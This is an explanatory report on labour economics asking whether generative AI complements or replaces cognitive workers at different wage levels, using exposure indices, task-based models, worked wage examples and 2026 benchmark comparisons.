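# Does AI complement or replace cognitive workers, and does the answer differ between high and low earners?

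## What does it mean for AI to complement or replace a worker, and where do cognitive workers sit in the wage distribution?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or analysis from plain instructions. It works on the same material as cognitive workers, whose jobs consist mainly of handling information through tasks such as writing, analysing, coding, advising and administering. The Harvard labour economist Lawrence Katz (2025) observed in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that conventional computing mostly automates routine tasks, while AI can learn and so may take on non-routine ones too. This has revived an old question in labour economics for a new group of workers, which is whether AI makes them worth more to employers or lets employers manage with fewer of them. The answer may differ between a lawyer and a data entry clerk.

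A technology with zero average effect on wages might leave every wage unchanged, or it might raise half of them by 10 percent and cut the other half by 10 percent. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) found a hint of such a split in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, a working paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a US research organisation. They compared hourly wages with how often people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the tasks of each occupation. More use was associated with 0.5 percent higher pay. They then separated conversations in which Claude did the whole task from those in which it helped a person do it. According to Equitable Growth's summary of the work, *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence*, having Claude do the whole task was associated with 2.3 percent lower wages, and having it help was associated with 2.5 percent higher wages.

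The signs of these estimates are more trustworthy than their sizes. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns express each figure as the wage change associated with a 1 percent change in exposure. Taken literally, this implies that an occupation with twice the exposure pays about 40 percent more, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the overall link as minor. They also compare different jobs at one point in time, so the results cannot show that AI changed anyone's pay. People in well-paid jobs may simply prefer to keep doing the work themselves.

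### The basic terms, in one office job

A market research analyst gathers sales figures, sorts survey answers, builds tables, writes a report and explains it to a client. Each of these is a task, a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030 released in September 2026, divides the tasks in a job into four groups: unchanged, augmented, automated and new. The client meeting might be unchanged. If the analyst drafts the report with a chatbot and finishes sooner, that task is augmented, meaning the worker still does it, but better or faster. If software sorts the survey answers, that task is automated, meaning AI does it in place of the worker. Somebody may then have to audit the sorted answers, which would be a new task.

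AI automates tasks, and whether that is good or bad for analysts depends on how many analysts firms then want to hire. AI complements a group of workers if it raises demand for their labour at a given wage, and substitutes for them if it lowers that demand. A firm that automates a third of its analysts' tasks could end up wanting more analysts or fewer.

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, give a small numerical example that happens to fit. A firm makes reports out of software and analyst time, and both count equally:

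Y = [0.5·A^ρ + 0.5·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the number of reports, A the amount of software, H the amount of analyst time, and ρ sets how easily the firm can swap software for analyst time. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is high when swapping is easy. With 10 units of each input, the firm makes 10 reports, whatever ρ is. An AI upgrade then doubles what the software can do, so A is effectively 20.

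- If swapping is hard (ρ = −1, elasticity 0.5), output rises to 13.3 reports.
- If swapping is easy (ρ = 0.8, elasticity 5), output rises to 14.8.

That difference has a large effect on the analysts. If clients want only ten reports, the same formula implies that the firm needs 6.7 units of analyst time where swapping is hard and 1.8 where it is easy. If the firm can instead sell any number of reports at the old price, an extra unit of analyst time is worth 78 percent more than before where swapping is hard and 8 percent more where it is easy, so the firm wants more analysts in both cases. Demand for analysts therefore depends as much on how many reports clients will buy as on the software. The demand elasticity measures clients' response to price as the percentage by which purchases of a product rise when its price falls by one percent.

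Steele and Cruz use the word "complementary" more narrowly, for any case with an elasticity of substitution below one. Their definition describes how the work gets done but doesn't cover whether anyone buys the extra reports. In the sense used from here on, AI can be hard to substitute for analysts and still reduce the demand for them.

### How researchers score exposure

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It does not measure whether pay rises or falls. Nearly all exposure scores are based on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists close to 19,000 tasks across some 900 occupations.

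The best-known method comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, *Science*, 2024). Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time each task on the list takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do that, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. Economists still use these ratings in 2026, although they describe the systems of 2023.

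Edward Felten and his co-authors had started from AI applications instead in 2021. They took ten that were improving fast, such as reading comprehension, translation and image recognition, and asked 2,000 online survey workers whether each could help with each of 52 human abilities in O\*NET. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on the abilities that respondents linked to AI. The two approaches correlate fairly well, but they rank very different occupations as most exposed. Steele and Cruz list genetic counselors and financial examiners as the most exposed on the Felten scores, and telephone operators and telemarketers on the Eloundou group's rating of full automation.

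Both methods estimate what AI could do. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people ask Claude to do by matching conversations to O\*NET tasks. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined the two kinds of evidence into a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts only if the Eloundou scores rate it feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use then gets full weight and augmenting use half. In computing and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered 33 percent. Programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers had 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers, including cooks and mechanics, had no coverage.

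Claude's usage records can miss tasks that people do with another company's model or a specialised legal or medical product. Claude's users also tend to do well-paid work. Built In's *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job* reported that in February 2026 the tasks people brought to Claude belonged to occupations paying an average of $47.90 an hour, compared with $37.30 for all US workers. The label "automated" means only that a user gave Claude an instruction and left it to do the task, so a worker can automate a task and keep their job, for example by having Claude translate a letter while they do other work.

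Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns define exposure in yet another way, as an occupation's share of all Claude conversations. College teachers score 20 percent on this measure, partly because the wage survey combines 37 teaching occupations into one. This does not mean that AI does a fifth of a professor's job.

### Exposure by wage level

The newest evidence comes from *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, November 2026), which used seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to re-rate every O\*NET task based on what a current AI agent can do. For each task, the models were also given recent news and research passages and a description of the workplace, and had to identify the step that takes up most of the time. One released version of the ratings ignores usage data, and another gives more weight to the models whose ratings best match recorded Claude use.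 The paper then sorts US workers into five equal groups by the median wage of their occupation.

| Fifth of workers | Median wage of their occupations | Eloundou scores (2023) | New index, no usage data | New index, fitted to Claude use | Workers in occupations above 0.5: Eloundou / fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $24,000–30,000 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 4.7% / 0.5% |
| Second | $30,000–38,000 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 33.7% / 23.9% |
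| Middle | $38,000–49,000 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 25.2% / 21.9% |
| Fourth | $49,000–77,000 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 40.8% / 30.6% |
| Highest | $77,000–202,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 34.2% / 38.4% |

Average exposure rises with pay in every version, but unevenly. The second-lowest fifth of earners has a larger share of workers in highly exposed occupations than the middle fifth, probably because many office and administrative jobs pay below the median and consist almost entirely of paperwork. Cognitive workers therefore include a large group of clerks and customer service staff in the lower half of the wage distribution and a larger, more varied group of professionals above them.

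How steeply exposure rises with pay depends on the measure. The top fifth is 2.8 times as exposed as the bottom fifth on the Eloundou scores, 3.9 times on the new index without usage data and 4.9 times on the version fitted to Claude usage. Mouchel and colleagues warn that the fitted version reflects who uses Claude, because fitting favours models that give low scores wherever Claude's users do not work, even if AI could help there. They recommend the version without usage data for describing what AI can do.

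The count of exposed workers is even less certain, and the disagreement is almost entirely about scoring rather than AI. The Eloundou method gives a task half a point if AI could speed it up only with additional software, and data cannot determine the right weight. If such tasks get no credit, 5.5 million Americans work in highly exposed occupations according to the 2023 scores, and 8.6 million according to the fitted index. If they get full credit, the 2023 scores give the higher count, 74.1 million against 45.0 million.

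Scores for individual occupations also change a lot. Market research analysts go from 0.50 on the 2023 scores to 0.89 on the fitted index, and paralegals go from 0.53 to 0.86. Court reporters, who work live and in person, drop from 0.96 to 0.21.

Exposure to AI generally rises with pay but is slightly lower in the best-paid occupations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) ranks 767 US occupations by mean pay, and exposure rises from 0.18 in the lowest tenth to 0.50 in the ninth, then falls to 0.45 in the highest. The most exposed occupations have a median wage of $54,510, well below the $75,302 for those in the 0.4 to 0.5 band. Doctors and chief executives partly explain this, since Steele and Cruz find that the best-paid jobs have only about average exposure. Indian graduates show a similar pattern. In *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), the extra pay associated with an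 exposed job is largest a little below the middle of the graduate distribution, among clerical and junior professional workers, because top earners include both software engineers and physicians.

Older measures disagree with this. Steele and Cruz compared six sets of scores and found that exposure rises with salary in the four most recent. A 2018 measure of suitability for machine learning showed no relation to salary. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2017 automation probabilities showed a strong negative relation, because they assumed that machines lacked creative and social skill. I would not average the old scores with the new, because language models have undermined that assumption. Among measures built with language models in mind, it is about as settled as anything in this field that better-paid workers are more exposed, up to somewhere near the top tenth of earners. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns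 find the same for US workers of every race and both sexes.

### Three ways to rank workers

"High earner" has at least three meanings in this literature, and studies that seem to contradict each other often use different ones. Some researchers rank all workers in the economy by their own pay, using wage percentiles, or quantiles. The 90th percentile is the wage that one worker in ten exceeds, though it can also mean the 90th percentile among people with the same education and experience, a distinction that matters for the statistics. Others rank occupations by average pay, so every paralegal is treated as earning what paralegals typically earn. Still others rank workers within one occupation or firm, such as novices and veterans.

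A junior programmer can place very differently in these rankings. In an invented example, a firm pays a junior $60,000 and its programmers $110,000 on average. The junior is a low earner within the firm but comfortably in the upper half of the whole economy, since $60,000 matches the median pay of occupations in the fourth fifth of the table above. A ranking of occupations hides the junior's lower pay because it places all programmers at their average. If AI helps juniors most and their pay catches up with their seniors', the pay gap within the profession narrows while the gap between the junior and a cook widens.

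The table from Mouchel and colleagues ranks occupations but weights them by headcount. Massenkoff and McCrory also start from occupations, but they compare the earnings of the people in them. In the three months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more on average than those with no exposure. Katz's slides for his talk, *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, list experiments in writing, customer support and software, in which novices gained most. These experiments belong to the third ranking and do not directly measure effects on the national wage distribution.

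Occupational scores also give novices and veterans in the same job the same number, which is probably wrong. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, asking what share of their work AI could already do on its own. People with at least 15 years of experience gave answers roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. These are opinions from a sample with a large share of programmers, but they suggest that exposure varies within jobs as well as between them.

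### Wage inequality since 1980

US wage inequality rose substantially from 1980 until about 2015. Katz attributes 54 percent of the rise since 1980 to a growing premium for education after high school. The other main part is widening gaps among college graduates, including the rise of the top 1 percent. Computers raised the demand for graduates while growth in the number of graduates slowed. The education premium explains 75 percent of the increase between 1980 and 2000 but only 33 percent of the increase between 2000 and 2023, so differences between people with similar schooling have become more important. Over the last decade inequality has narrowed modestly, though it remains high by historical standards, and the college premium has been flat since 2015. Both changes began years before ChatGPT, so a narrowing in the wage data after 2022 is not by itself evidence that AI caused it. Katz's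 standard model, which tracks the supply of and demand for graduates, predicts a higher college premium in the 2020s than actually occurred. His slides list remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible reasons, each with a question mark.

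## How can automating part of a job raise its pay?

Airport check-in machines print boarding passes and assign seats, which gate agents used to do. The same computers let agents quickly find another flight for a passenger who has missed one. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, uses this example in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (2013) to show that one technology can replace workers in some tasks and help them in others. An agent who used to spend half the day on boarding passes can now spend all of it rebooking passengers. Whether that pays better depends on how much rebooking airlines want and how many people can do it.

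Economists study the automation of part of a job with the task-based framework. In this framework, production requires many tasks, and a firm gives each one to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. A worker's wage then depends on the value of the tasks that remain. Older models gave labour and machines fixed roles, so a machine could never take over a worker's task. In those models, technology that made any group of workers more productive raised the pay of skilled and unskilled workers alike.

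### Computers and routine work

Firms that bought computers also hired more graduates, and nobody had a good explanation for this. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed the framework to explain it by what computers could do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as in bookkeeping or monitoring the temperature of a steel line. Tasks were nonroutine if nobody could write the rules down, as in driving through city traffic or making a persuasive argument.

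Their model has one equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) · N^β

In a model where people and computers are interchangeable in routine work, no employer will pay a person more for that work than a computer costs, so each 1 percent fall in the price of computing cuts the routine wage by 1 percent. Firms also respond to cheaper computing by using much more routine work. This makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive, just as a thorough search of past cases improves a lawyer's argument. The ratio of the nonroutine wage to the routine wage rises by 1/β percent for each 1 percent fall in the price of computing, where β is the weight of nonroutine work in production.

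Suppose β is 0.5 and both kinds of work pay $20 an hour. If computing gets 10 percent cheaper, routine work pays $18 and nonroutine work about $22.20. Someone who splits the week evenly between the two earns about $20.10 an hour, almost the same as before. Someone who can spend the whole week on nonroutine work earns about $22.20. In this model, automating half a job raises its pay only if the worker can put the freed hours into the other half and is good at it.

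To test the model, Autor and his co-authors matched the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations to census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that relied more on routine work in 1960 tended to adopt computers faster. An extra 10 percentage points of routine work went with a rank 19 points higher in computer use by 1997, although routine work explained only a tenth of the variation between industries. After 1970 Americans did less routine work and more analysis, negotiation and management. This shift was small in the 1960s, before most industries had computers, and sped up in each later decade. Autor and his co-authors estimate that changes in tasks explain 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes in the work done under the same job title. The data compare workers by education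 and occupation, so they cannot show whether the best-paid people in a given job gained more than the worst-paid.

*AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that nonroutine tasks are no longer necessarily safe from automation, because generative AI models learn unwritten rules from large amounts of data. The reasoning about wages still holds. It requires only that machines do some tasks more cheaply than people and that the remaining tasks are still necessary.

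### How a firm assigns a task

Firms don't always use a machine that can do a task. Autor's example is Nissan, which used many robots to assemble cars in Japan but far fewer in India, where the robots could do the same work but wages were about a tenth as high.

The same comparison applies to AI, but with more costs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that adds up the costs of developing an AI system, running it and dealing with its expected mistakes. For example, a person might do a task for $20, while an AI system costs $100,000 to set up and $2 per use. If the firm needs the task done 5,000 times, AI costs $22 each time and the person keeps the work. At 50,000 times, AI costs $4 each time and replaces the person. But if each use of AI also carries $18 of expected legal or reputational damage, its cost rises to $22 and the person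 keeps the work. The model describes what a cost-minimising firm would do and contains no data on what firms actually do.

Daron Acemoglu and Autor built the full version of the framework in 2011, with low-, middle- and high-skilled workers and tasks ranked from simplest to most complex. High-skilled workers may be better at everything, but their advantage is largest in complex tasks. A firm gives each task to the workers with the lowest cost per unit, which is their hourly cost divided by the units they complete in an hour. Suppose a high-skilled worker costs $60 an hour and completes six units of some task, or $10 a unit. A middle-skilled worker costs $30 and completes four, or $7.50 a unit, and a low-skilled worker costs $18 and completes two, or $9 a unit. The firm gives the task to the middle-skilled worker, even though the high-skilled worker is faster.

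Now suppose a machine can do that task for $1 a unit, so the middle-skilled worker has to switch to another. In a harder task, where high-skilled workers charge $20 a unit, she completes only 1.2 units an hour and earns $24. In a simpler task, where low-skilled workers complete five units an hour at $3.60 each, she completes six and earns $21.60. She chooses the harder task, and her hourly pay falls from $30 to $24 because she has lost the work she was best at. But output is now cheaper, so customers buy more of it and firms need more of the harder task. If that raises the price of the harder task above $25 a unit, she earns more than she did before automation.

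Both forces operate at once, and theory alone doesn't determine which is stronger. Autor judged that a real fall in pay for the displaced group was possible and "perhaps even likely" in realistic cases. In the model, middle-skilled pay can fall even when technology takes over no tasks. If a new tool makes high-skilled workers more productive, firms may give them work that middle-skilled workers used to do. For example, a lawyer who drafts contracts faster with a chatbot may stop sending them to a paralegal.

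### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave these forces the names that most later studies use. Their 2018 paper, *The Race between Man and Machine*, describes an economy in which firms keep automating old tasks while new ones appear. The displacement effect is the fall in labour demand when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in labour demand when automation makes production cheaper and output grows. New tasks also raise labour demand, because people usually do new work before anyone learns how to automate it.

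The simplest version has each task take a fixed share of total spending. If people do a share s of all tasks, then total wages are s times output, and the average wage is:

w = s · (Y / L)

where Y is output and L is the number of workers. Automation lowers s and raises Y/L. If machines reduce the share of tasks that people do from 80 to 70 percent, s falls by an eighth, and output per worker has to rise by 14.3 percent just to keep the average wage where it was. New tasks raise s again.

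A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace "so-so automation." Firms save enough to switch, so workers lose the task, but prices barely fall and there is little extra output to create work elsewhere. An AI system that does the task at a hundredth of the cost displaces the same worker but leaves customers with far more money to spend.

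Displacement in the United States came to 16 percent between 1987 and 2016, and new tasks made up for 10 percent, according to Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, an article on a later paper by the two economists. Acemoglu added that the new tasks of the 1960s to 1980s mostly helped low-skilled workers, while later ones came more slowly and went to high-skilled workers. So new tasks can widen the pay gap while adding work.

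### A worked example

The demand elasticity determines whether the productivity effect exceeds the displacement effect in a single occupation. Suppose a service, such as preparing a standard tax return, takes one hour of labour. AI cuts this to 0.6 hours at no cost, and competition keeps the price equal to the cost of labour. Let the old wage, price, quantity and hours worked all equal 1, and let e be the demand elasticity.

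1. The price of the service is now 0.6w, where w is the new wage.
2. Customers buy (0.6w)^(−e) services.
3. Each service takes 0.6 hours, so employers want 0.6 · (0.6w)^(−e) hours, which simplifies to 0.6^(1−e) · w^(−e).
4. With a labour supply elasticity of 1, a 1 percent higher wage draws 1 percent more hours into the occupation, so workers offer w hours.
5. The wage settles where the two are equal: w = 0.6^(1−e) · w^(−e). Multiplying both sides by w^e gives w^(1+e) = 0.6^(1−e), and therefore

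w = 0.6^((1−e)/(1+e))

| | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours employers want at the old wage | −23% | 0 | +67% |
| New wage | −16% | 0 | +19% |
| Hours worked | −16% | 0 | +19% |
| Price of the service | −49% | −40% | −29% |
| Services sold | +41% | +67% | +98% |

The first row shows whether AI complements or substitutes for these workers, because it holds the wage fixed. The same time saving makes AI a substitute if e is 0.5 and a complement if e is 2. If e is exactly 1, AI is neither, because serving the extra customers takes up all the time it saved.

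Each assumption affects the result, some of them a lot.

The effect on pay depends on how easily workers can enter or leave the occupation. If nobody can, the wage falls by 40 percent for e = 0.5 and rises by 29 percent for e = 2. If people can move in and out very easily, the wage hardly changes, and the number of jobs falls by 23 percent for e = 0.5 and rises by 67 percent for e = 2. A long training requirement therefore protects pay when demand grows, but makes it hard for workers to leave when it doesn't.

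Suppose instead that the AI costs 0.3 per service, three quarters of the labour cost it saves at the old wage. With e = 2, the wage now falls by 12 percent, whereas free AI raised it by 19 percent. This is an example of so-so automation. With e = 0.5, the wage falls by 25 percent and no further, because at that wage some firms find it just as cheap to do without the AI, as Nissan did in India.

If price equals labour cost, customers get the entire saving. If firms instead have enough market power to keep the old price, they sell no more services, so whatever the value of e, they need 40 percent fewer hours and pay 40 percent less in wages, and their owners keep the difference.

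The example assumes the 24 minutes saved and the 36 remaining involve the same kind of work. In real jobs, AI may take over the tedious part or the difficult part, and which part it takes affects who can do the rest.

This assumes that everything else, including customers' incomes and the prices of rival services, stays the same. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise work by the economist James Bessen on what happens when incomes also grow. Richer households buy more health care but not many more cars or fridges, so productivity gains in one industry can create jobs in another.

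Nobody has a reliable value of e for most cognitive work. A company runs its payroll once a month however little it costs, so e for payroll clerks is probably well below 1. Demand for software seems far less limited, since most organisations want programs they can't afford. Even for software, e could fall over time, because customers eventually have enough of almost anything.

The value of e also depends on how many firms adopt AI. An accounting firm that uses AI before its rivals can cut prices and win their clients, so it faces a high e and may well hire and pay more. Once every firm has the same tool, none can win clients this way, and only the public's total demand for accounting matters. Rising pay at early adopters is therefore weak evidence that pay will rise across the occupation.

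### Why augmentation can lower pay

As long as the hours are interchangeable, the formula is the same whether AI saves the 24 minutes by automating part of the tax return or by augmenting the accountant at every step. With e = 0.5, the augmented accountant's pay falls 16 percent. She produces more, but so do her colleagues, and together they need fewer hours than before to do all the returns that customers want.

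If only one accountant had the tool, she could do two thirds more returns at the going price and earn two thirds more. The price falls because every accountant has it, which is easy to miss when considering one worker at a time.

A workplace where people and AI share the work also doesn't prove that AI complements the people. Banerjee and colleagues make this point about their own model. A firm may keep a person involved because a rule requires it, or because the person costs the same as the AI. A bank that has a person review every AI-written report could employ a tenth of the analysts it once did.

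Automation and augmentation affect wages differently when tasks differ in difficulty. Automation removed the gate agent's easiest work, but in another job it might remove the hardest. The wage then depends on whether the remaining tasks need scarcer or more common skills, a factor the one-service formula leaves out.

### Ripple effects and US wages since 1980

In the example with e = 0.5, hours in the occupation fell by 16 percent. The displaced workers usually look for work elsewhere, which spreads the losses to other occupations. Suppose the occupation employed 100,000 people and the 16,000 who leave all move into an occupation with 200,000 workers. That occupation now has 8 percent more people looking for work. If its demand for labour has an elasticity of 1 and nobody leaves, pay there falls by about 7 percent, although AI has not affected any of its tasks. Economists call this a ripple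 effect. It reduces the loss for the displaced workers, who can move, and passes part of it to people who may have had no exposure to the technology.

Acemoglu and Restrepo put the whole framework to work on US data in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and country of birth, and asked how much of each group's work machines had taken over between 1980 and 2016. Since nobody records this directly, they built it up from industries. For each group and each industry they multiplied:

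- the share of the group's earnings that came from that industry in 1980,
- how concentrated the group was in the industry's routine jobs, compared with the average worker there, and
- the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income that they could attribute to automation, judging by its adoption of robots, specialised machinery and software.

A group's task displacement is the sum of its displacement in each industry. Suppose a group earned 40 percent of its wages in car making and was 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as other car workers, and automation cut labour's share in car making by 20 percent. If nothing changed in its other industries, its task displacement would be 0.4 × 1.5 × 20 percent, or 12 percent.

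Task displacement explained between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over the four decades. Relative wages fell most for groups that specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly, especially men without college degrees. People with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks, and their wages rose most. The link between task displacement and wages held when Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for market power, the decline of unions, and investment in equipment that does not automate tasks.

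That is a strong result for a single explanation, but it covers only part of wage inequality. It comes from comparing the average pay of 500 groups across the economy, so it cannot explain why two male graduates of the same age earn very different amounts. Katz's figures showed that such gaps have mattered more since 2000. The comparison also shows only relative losses. If automation raised everyone's pay by 5 percent through cheaper goods, the comparison would miss it, because every group would have gained equally.

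To work out actual wage levels, Acemoglu and Restrepo added the productivity effect and the ripple effects using a model of the whole economy. They estimated how strongly groups of workers compete for the same tasks, which determines how much a loss for one group lowers another's pay. In their calculations, inequality changes a lot but productivity rises only modestly, as one would expect from so-so automation. Economists have since applied this approach to AI.

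The basic version of the framework assumes that displaced workers find new jobs at once, perhaps at lower pay. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors stress that these workers may instead be unemployed for a while, lack the skills for the jobs on offer, or face employers who hire fewer people rather than cut wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work on lost wage premiums also drops the assumption that competition sets all wages. A model without these frictions probably understates how much the transition harms displaced workers.

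The 2022 measure cannot be applied unchanged to generative AI because it identifies vulnerable jobs by how routine they are. Del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues suggest classifying tasks as simple or complex by how much knowledge they require, how unclear the goal is, how much they depend on other tasks and how much context they need. A task counts as complex if it scores high on at least three of the four. By this test, translating a standard letter is probably simple, even though learning a language takes years, and settling a dispute between two departments is probably complex, even though it requires no formal qualification.

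## Why might AI help high earners and replace low earners, or the reverse?

Software that searches old court cases might save a lawyer an hour a day but do most of a paralegal's work. The tax-return formula would treat the two workers the same. To work out who gains, economists have to estimate which parts of a job AI can do and what the remaining parts are worth. Their answers differ partly because they disagree about what AI is good at.

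### Core and side skills

In *The rise of generative AI*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Auer, Köpfer and Švéda (2024) simulated how AI of increasing ability would affect 711 US occupations. The simulation combines O\*NET ratings with an assumption about what AI could do, and the paper contains no data on how AI has affected jobs.

O\*NET rates up to 35 cognitive skills in each occupation, such as writing or mathematics, by how important the skill is and what level of difficulty the job needs. Speaking is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need a higher level because they argue in court. Auer and colleagues give AI a single capability score on the same difficulty scale, which runs from 0 to 6. A skill becomes exposed once AI's score reaches the level the job needs. At 2.0, AI could manage the speaking that a forklift driver needs. At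 4.0 it could match a psychiatrist's skill at persuasion, and at 5.0 a judge's critical thinking. To count only time spent at a computer, the simulation multiplies the share of skills within AI's reach by the share of working time at a computer, which GPT-4 estimated from task descriptions.

For each occupation, the most important third of the skills are core skills, usually about 11 out of 33, and the rest are side skills. The BIS paper then uses two measures:

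- substitution = core exposure
- complementarity = side exposure − core exposure

An AI that can keep books gives a doctor more time for patients, but it does a bookkeeper's main work. To illustrate the second measure with invented numbers, suppose a legal clerk and a lawyer each spend 80 percent of their time at a computer and use six equally weighted skills. The clerk's core skills have difficulties of 3.0 and 3.2, and the side skills 2.2, 2.5, 2.8 and 3.4. The lawyer's core skills have difficulties of 4.4 and 4.8, and the side skills 3.0, 3.3, 3.5 and 4.1.

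| AI capability | Clerk: side / core exposure | Clerk: complementarity | Lawyer: side / core exposure | Lawyer: complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 60% / 0% | 60 | 0% / 0% | 0 |
| 3.7 | 80% / 80% | 0 | 60% / 0% | 60 |
| 5.0 | 80% / 80% | 0 | 80% / 80% | 0 |

Both jobs go through a period when AI does the minor work and the person does the main work, but this period starts and ends earlier for the clerk.

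The full simulation gives the same pattern. Auer and colleagues rank occupations by average pay, weighted by the number of workers. At a capability of 3.0, the top quarter of the wage distribution has 5 percent of its core skills and 27 percent of its side skills exposed. At 4.0, the top quarter has about 20 percent of its core skills and 62 percent of its side skills exposed, while the bottom quarter has about 25 percent of both exposed. Complementarity in the bottom quarter peaks at about 15 percent near capability 2.5. In the top quarter it peaks at about 50 percent near 3.7, then drops sharply because AI begins to reach core skills too. The simulation therefore predicts a small, early benefit for low earners and a larger, later one for high earners, with replacement following in both cases.

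The simulation doesn't include wages, prices or customers, so a complementarity of 50 percent doesn't mean a 50 percent pay rise. The accountant whose pay fell by 16 percent because of helpful software would still count as a winner.

The figures for the bottom quarter are also weak evidence about cognitive workers, because most of these jobs are physical. Their exposure stops at about 25 percent because the workers spend so little time at a computer. The simulation applies the same computer share to every skill in a job, so if a care assistant spends a fifth of her day filling in charts on a screen, a fifth of her skill at looking after patients can count as exposed. The clerks are a better guide to low-paid cognitive work. At a capability of 3.0, office and administrative support already has almost 40 percent exposure, compared with 10 to 25 percent in most other fields.

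### Where AI is on the curve in 2026

Auer and colleagues checked which level of AI capability would reproduce other researchers' estimates of exposure, but they did not measure capability itself. A capability of 3.2 matches a 2023 estimate by Goldman Sachs economists, and 3.6 matches the Eloundou scores. These matches suggest that the systems of 2023 were already close to the top quarter's peak. The comparison is loose because the Eloundou raters included tasks that AI could only speed up. The peaks would also come at a capability about 0.5 lower if half of all skills, instead of a third, counted as core.

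Tests against professionals are more direct. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, collected tasks in 44 occupations from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In 2025 the best model won or tied against the professionals' work 47.6 percent of the time, Gizmodo reported. *Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026) compared experts' work with that of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The model won or tied on 80 percent of computing and mathematical tasks, 69 percent in architecture and engineering, 57 percent in business and finance, and 28 percent in healthcare. Each group had few tasks, so the uncertainty range runs from 40 to 100 percent for computing and from 8 to 63 percent for healthcare.

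Junior professionals do worse than AI in some comparisons. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), 12 licensed junior accountants attempted four well-defined tasks for Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks. They averaged about 37 percent, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. For longer tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, which take professionals hours, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a best score of 75.5 percent for agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps.

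AI does much worse at the hardest specialist work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, set tasks in 11 valuable fields, including chip design, law and trading, and the best model scored 12 percent. They designed the test to be difficult for the strongest models, so it probably represents the hardest professional work better than typical work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead. Reliability is also a problem on easier work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on only 31 percent of its attempts at questions about professional documents.

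These tests score tasks and the BIS scale rates skills, so placing 2026 on the curve takes some judgment. AI has probably surpassed the side skills of nearly every desk job and the core skills of many clerks and junior professionals. Some high earners are probably past their peak and others still approaching it. Programmers, whose tasks Claude covers more than any other occupation's, may already be on the falling side, while physicians are more likely to be still on the rising side. A single capability score cannot represent these differences, and Auer and colleagues acknowledge that AI might master mathematics long before negotiation.

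### Codified and tacit knowledge

Preparing accounts is a junior accountant's main job but a side task for the partner who reviews them. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis explains this difference by the kind of knowledge each has. Codified knowledge, such as a tax rule, can be written down and taught, while tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which client has forgotten to mention something, comes from experience and is hard to put into words. If AI supplies only codified knowledge, it replaces the most expert work a new graduate can do, which is the least expert part of a veteran's job.

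In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, a client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly found that she would qualify for a large tax break on either date, but it did not warn her that she would lose it if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. The rule is codified, but advisers learn from practice that sales often slip and that the client needs to know about the deadline.

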